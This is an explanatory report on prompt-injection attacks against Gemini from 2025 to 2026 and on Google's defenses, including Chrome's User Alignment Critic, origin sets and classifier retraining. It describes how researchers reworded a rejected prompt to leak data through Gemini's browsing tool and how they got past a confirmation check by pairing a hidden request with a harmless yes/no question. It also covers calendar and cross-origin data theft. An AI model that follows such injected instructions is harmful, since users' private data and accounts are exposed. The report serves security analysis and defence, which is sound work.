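The first flaw was in Gemini Cloud Assist, which explains the logs of programs running on Google's cloud. Anyone who could contact a public program could leave text in its log, and Gemini then showed the administrator a phishing link from that text. Google stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries.

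The second involved a version of Gemini that personalizes answers using the user's search history. A malicious website could add searches to that history, and Gemini followed the instructions in them. Gemini produced a link containing the user's saved information, which would leak if the user clicked it. Google withdrew the vulnerable model and continued to harden the feature.

The third flaw was in the tool Gemini uses to fetch web pages. Gemini rejected Tenable's first prompt as suspicious, but a reworded one made it request a page from Tenable's server with the user's saved information in the address. This leak worked like the image leak, except that Gemini's own tool made the request instead of the user's browser. The markdown sanitizer could not stop it because the sanitizer acts on the answer Gemini displays, and the data had been sent before there was an answer. Google says it now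 prevents the browsing tool from leaking data this way.

Data can also leave without any web request from Gemini. In January 2026, Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* reported that researchers had made Gemini write private calendar data into the description of a new event, where an attacker could read it. DeepMind had tested much the same route in its calendar scenarios in 2025. Fixed rules reliably block the routes they cover, but Google has to find every route, and each new tool may add one.

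### What a user's "yes" can authorize

Or Yair of SafeBreach, who wrote the invitation study with two others, attacked Gemini again after Google's fixes. According to SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Yair reported the new findings on 17 August 2025, Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that it had mitigated them, and SafeBreach published them on 3 June 2026. The instructions now arrived in a message notification, which Gemini's voice assistant on Android read when the user asked for new messages. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the attack required no malicious app on the victim's phone.

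Gemini now refused every delayed tool invocation Yair tried. By trial and error, Yair inferred that a new check compared the user's reply with what Gemini had just said. Gemini would open a window if it had asked about the window and the user had said yes. Yair therefore made Gemini ask two questions together. One was about opening the window, and it was either in a language the user didn't know or in on-screen link text that the assistant didn't read aloud. The other was a harmless question the user understood, such as whether they were still there. When the user said yes to the harmless question, Gemini opened the window.

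The same trick made Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a daily reading of the user's messages. Yair also got Gemini to start a Zoom video call, which required getting past the link check as well. Gemini refused websites that Safe Browsing did not recognize as safe, but it followed a redirect from a safe site into the Zoom app. SafeBreach simulated this redirect on the test phone. Yair's trial and error in the summer of 2025 was far less demanding than the months of expert work assumed in the second risk ratings, though Google's defenses differed from the five measures in those ratings.

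According to SafeBreach, Google fixed the problem by improving its content classifier, which can catch the malicious notification before Gemini acts on it. SafeBreach does not mention any change to how Gemini matches a reply to a question. If Google did not change the matching, a notification that gets past the classifier could exploit it again.

The confirmation failed because the deceived model wrote the question. It would be much safer for ordinary software to write it from the function call about to run. In the passport example, the user would need to see the attacker's address and the full text of the message, because a bare question about sending an email would reveal neither. The user must also be able to read or hear the question, and the answer should authorize only that action.

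Even an accurate confirmation question may not stop an attack. A user who only wanted a summary will probably notice something is wrong when Gemini asks to send an email. If the user asked for a reply, the attack is harder to detect, as it was for the user instruction classifier, because the user expects the question and has to read the message closely to find the passport number. Nassi and colleagues argue that security should not depend on users, most of whom are not experts. They left a countdown with a cancel button out of their second ratings for that reason, but some of the measures they did count ask the user for confirmation.

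Wen thinks some actions should not be fully automated and that "users should be in the loop", but it is hard to decide how often to ask them. If Gemini asked for approval ten times a day and one attack arrived in a year, the user would see 3,650 requests and should approve all but one. Most people would soon stop reading them. The rarity of attacks, which Wen finds reassuring, strengthens this habit and so makes confirmation less effective.

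Gemini could ask users for confirmation less often by asking only about risky actions, but Google would then have to decide in advance which actions are risky. The damage an action does once is a poor guide to its risk. Reading out the day's messages once does little harm, but if a user had mistakenly approved SafeBreach's scheduled task, Gemini would have read them out every evening.

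## December 2025 to late 2026: limits on what a deceived agent can do

An agent with few powers can do little harm, even if an attacker deceives it and the user approves every request without reading. Díaz and colleagues made limited powers a principle for Google's agents in May 2025. In December, Google applied the principle to Chrome, where it was preparing to let Gemini click, type and shop for users. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls the model that plans these actions "inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection", because it reads web pages that attackers can add text to. Google still trains the model to resist these attacks, but most of Chrome's new design deals with cases where that training fails.

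### A planner that reads pages and a critic that doesn't

Parker says the design was partly inspired by CaMeL, a Google DeepMind research project, and by the dual-LLM pattern. In that pattern, one model can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so it can't carry out an injected instruction.

A browsing agent is hard to split this way because it has to look at a page to know what to click next. Chrome's planning model therefore both reads pages and chooses actions. Google instead isolated a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which approves or rejects each action the planner proposes.

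Suppose a user asks Gemini to put a plain blue T-shirt in a shopping cart, and an attacker has hidden a trigger in a customer review on the shop's site. The planner reads the page with the help of spotlighting, which did poorly against an adaptive attack in DeepMind's tests. If the trigger works, the planner may propose an unrelated action, such as opening the user's email. The Critic compares this proposal with the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content, so the attacker can't use the review to persuade it. It rejects the action and prompts the planner to try again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

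The Critic closely resembles the user instruction classifier, which was the best of the three defenses compared earlier under adaptive attack, and it probably misses the same kind of attack. If the review leads the planner to pick an overpriced shirt from a dishonest seller, the proposed action is still to add a shirt to the cart, so the Critic may be unable to detect that anything is wrong. Parker acknowledges that the Critic has less context than the planner, but argues that its job is also simpler.

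Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the Critic directly. The Critic judges proposals from a planner that has read the attacker's text. If the metadata includes, for example, the words the planner proposes to type into a form, a deceived planner could pass on some of the attacker's wording. Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains, so it is hard to say how serious this is.

### Which websites the agent can use

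Under browsers' same-origin policy, a page from one origin (roughly, one website) cannot read or change a page from another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the bank account open in the next. An agent can undo this protection because it works across sites and uses the accounts the user is logged in to.

In Parker's design, Chrome keeps two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones. For the T-shirt task, the shop would be read-writable and a site that reviews clothes might be read-only. Advertisements on the shop's page often come from unrelated origins, which would be in neither set, so Chrome would not show their content to the model. This removes one place where an attacker could hide a trigger. The user's webmail would also be in neither set.

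When the planner tries to open a site outside the sets, a variant of the Critic first checks whether the site is relevant to the task. This variant also receives no untrusted web content. Chrome can enforce the sets strictly, but a model decides which sites go into them. If the user's task involves email, webmail belongs in the sets, so they no longer keep a deceived agent out of it.

The sets also limit only what moves between sites. The agent must be able to write to the shop's site to fill the cart, so the sets would not stop a deceived agent from posting private information in a review there, and another layer would have to catch that.

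In Chrome, ordinary software separately checks every web address that the model generates and allows only known, public ones. This should prevent leaks like the one Tenable found in Gemini's browsing tool, because an address invented to carry the user's data should fail the check even if the attacker has completely deceived the planner. If a page tries to send the browser to a new origin, the critic that vets the planner's choices also vets this move.

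### Detection and confirmation

A classifier runs in parallel with the planner and checks every page the agent sees for indirect prompt injection. Chrome blocks actions based on content that the classifier flags as a deliberate attempt to mislead the model. Parker says the classifier cannot flag everything.

Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and before it signs in to a site with a saved password. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords. For purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or leave the last step to the user. In the T-shirt task, the agent fills the cart and stops at the payment page so the user can pay.

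The protections differ in how much they depend on a model being right:

| Protection in Chrome | What makes the decision |
|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | A model |
| Origin sets | A model judges new sites; the browser can enforce the result |
| Check on model-generated addresses | A fixed rule |
| Injection classifier | A model |
| Confirmation for sensitive sites | A fixed list |
| Confirmation for payments and messages | Largely a model |

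The fixed rules are the easiest to trust, but they cover only narrow checks, such as whether an address is already known or whether a site is on a list. Chrome uses models to assess whether an action makes sense for the task. Google built the Critic with Gemini, so it may share some of the planner's weaknesses. But an attacker can't write to the Critic directly, so deceiving it should be considerably harder than deceiving the planner.

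Google tests its defenses as a whole with automated attacks from malicious sites that it builds in a sandbox. It prioritizes places where a single attack can reach many people, such as social media posts and ads, and attacks that cause lasting harm. Parker says the attack success rate guides engineering changes, but gives no figures.

### The first version and the browser study

Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them. Without a separate read-only set, Chrome lacked part of the planned protection against an agent reading content unrelated to the task.

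A few weeks later, two researchers at the University of Washington tested this kind of boundary in seven browsers with built-in AI agents or assistants. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes a malicious page that contains a frame from another site, such as the user's bank. The same-origin policy stops the page from reading the frame. But if the user asks for a summary and the agent can see both, an injected instruction can make the agent copy the frame's content into a form on the attacker's page. A malicious advertisement can also use this attack to steal from the page around it.

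The researchers carried out the full attack only on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, in its Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions, so the theft could work in them if a prompt injection succeeded. The study shows that, in early 2026, the barrier between sites in Chrome could be only as strong as Gemini's resistance to injection. The origin sets are meant to remove that dependence.

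The missing read-only set may explain the result. In Parker's full design, Chrome would hide an unrelated frame from the model, leaving the agent nothing to copy. But a frame from a site the task needed would remain visible, so the Critic and the other checks would still have to handle some cases.

Modern browsers provide some protection. The version of the attack with a bank in the frame works only if the bank's site allows other pages to embed it and its cookie settings are loose enough for the user to appear logged in there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner nevertheless put Chrome with Gemini on the "more powerful and thus riskier side", together with Atlas and Comet. They warned most strongly against Claude for Chrome, and found that Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security but less capable agents. Google acknowledged their report and, by their account, responded thoughtfully.

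By August 2026, Chrome's history labeled pages that the agent had opened in the background, according to *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026). The labels help a user or an employer investigate an attack afterwards, but don't stop it. The post describes limiting agents to relevant origins as something Google is "extending", and does not mention the read-only set.

Companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can also apply their data-loss rules to agents, for example to block a transfer of financial or personal data. An agent cannot open or export anything that the employee it works for cannot. This second restriction is sensible but doesn't address the main danger. In the passport email, the attacker exploits the user's own permission to see the passport number.

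Berschadski writes that Chrome requires explicit human approval before "any high-stakes action", whereas Parker wrote that the agent would try to pause. Berschadski doesn't describe a new mechanism that would justify the stronger claim.

### Faster repairs in Workspace

Chrome's design limits the damage from attacks that Google has not foreseen. For Gemini in Workspace, Google has also tried to shorten the time between discovering an attack and blocking it. In April 2026, Google described a process that starts with new attacks found by its own human testers, by automated attack programs, by outside researchers whom it pays for reports, and in published work by others. Staff build a central catalog of vulnerabilities by reproducing each attack, checking whether they already know it, classifying it by technique and impact, and assigning it to a team.

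Google then uses a system called Simula to generate variants of the catalogued attacks. It retrains its classifiers on some of these and keeps others for validation. For defenses that consist of instructions to a language model, engineers rewrite the instructions and measure whether the new version works better. Google also uses the new attacks in the adversarial training of Gemini itself.

Retraining a model takes time, so in urgent cases Google can instead change the settings for fixed rules, which are held in a central policy engine. These rules cover tool calls, web addresses and "tool chaining", which presumably means which tools Gemini may use one after another. If someone discovered the passport email, Google could in principle stop Gemini from sending mail straight after reading a message from a stranger, and relax the rule once a retrained classifier was ready.

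The quickest fixes include blocking text that matches a particular pattern, which Google presents as a temporary measure. Such a block is useful for a few days because it stops copies of the attack already in circulation. But an attacker can reword the trigger, so David C's objection to blocking known phrases applies here too.

If variants of the same attack appear in both the training and validation sets, a good validation result shows that a classifier recognizes that family of attacks. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier would recognize a different kind of attack, as Gemini 2.5's results on the calendar tool showed.

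Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps with each defense on and then off. These tests cover the whole product, but they use attacks that Google has already generated, so they are static unless Google also optimizes the attacks against the defense. Google may well have adaptive results too, since its automated attack programs revise their triggers. The post gives no success rates. Its only percentage is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which measures how fast the process runs.

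### How well newer Gemini models resist

The most recent independent figures are very good for Google. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by a company that sells AI security services, measures how often injected attacks succeed against models doing long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest success rates of the 22 models listed:

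| Model | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% | ±5.9 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, which would mean five successful attacks on Carbon (2.4%) and nine on Argon (4.3%). Those counts are too small to show which of the two is more secure, and Argon's lead over GPT-6 Astra could also be chance. The gap between either Gemini 4 model and Gemini 3.6 Flash is much too large to be chance. But it doesn't cleanly measure progress between generations, because Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper ones.

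Gemini's position has changed a great deal since Dziemian and colleagues' competition, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of 13 models to attack, though the two tests count different things. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* explains that an attack in the competition succeeded only if the agent performed the harmful action and hid it from the user. Competitors averaged nearly 600 attempts each, so they had many chances to learn from their failures.

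PromptArmor's attacks appear to be closer to static ones. The company generalizes attacks that its researchers have seen in the real world and inserts them into tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. In January 2025, Google explained that it makes its attacks as strong as possible because weak ones "do little to inform us" about a system's susceptibility. By that standard, a low score on FrontierBreach is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that Gemini 4 is secure.

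Carbon's 2.4% is therefore not directly comparable with the 53.6% that TAP achieved against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the gap does not show that Google has removed more than nine-tenths of the danger. The 53.6% is the success rate of the best trigger from a search, in a scenario that needs a single function call, while the 2.4% is an average over many attacks on longer and more varied tasks. A fair comparison would require running DeepMind's search against Gemini 4 in the same email and calendar scenarios. PromptArmor reports that it knows of no other benchmark that has recorded a successful attack on Carbon, which suggests that the usual collections of attacks have become too weak to test the newest models.

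Google's own jailbreak tests cannot fill this gap. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. These tests do not measure resistance to indirect prompt injection, for the reasons Shi and colleagues gave.

### Control of the whole computer

By late June 2026, Gemini could also control a user's computer (Montti, 2026, *Google Gemini Can Now Control Your Computer*). This makes limits on a deceived agent more important and harder to design. Chrome can separate websites because it knows the origin of everything it displays, but it cannot enforce that separation when an agent works in other programs. A mail program, for example, may show the user's draft beside a stranger's message in one window. A system could restrict the agent to certain programs or folders, but many tasks require the mail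 program, and an agent allowed to use it could read both the draft and the message.

A critic would be easier to carry over, since it needs only the user's goal and a description of the proposed action. But the description has to show what the action will do. If the agent works by clicking on the screen, the position of a click doesn't show whether it will save a file or send one to an attacker. Trusted software would have to identify the button, because a deceived agent could describe it falsely. Confirmations have the same problem. Chrome can recognize a bank from a list of websites, but a payment inside a desktop program may have no web address to check.

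Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that most of the least restrictive browser agents appeared to use the browser much as a person would. This lets an agent work with any site without special preparation, but it bypasses boundaries that browser engineers spent decades building. They argue that developers should carefully design the connections between the web, the agent, the browser and the user, rather than rely only on the model's resistance to prompt injection and the user's attention. An agent that can use every program on a computer has many more connections that need the same care.
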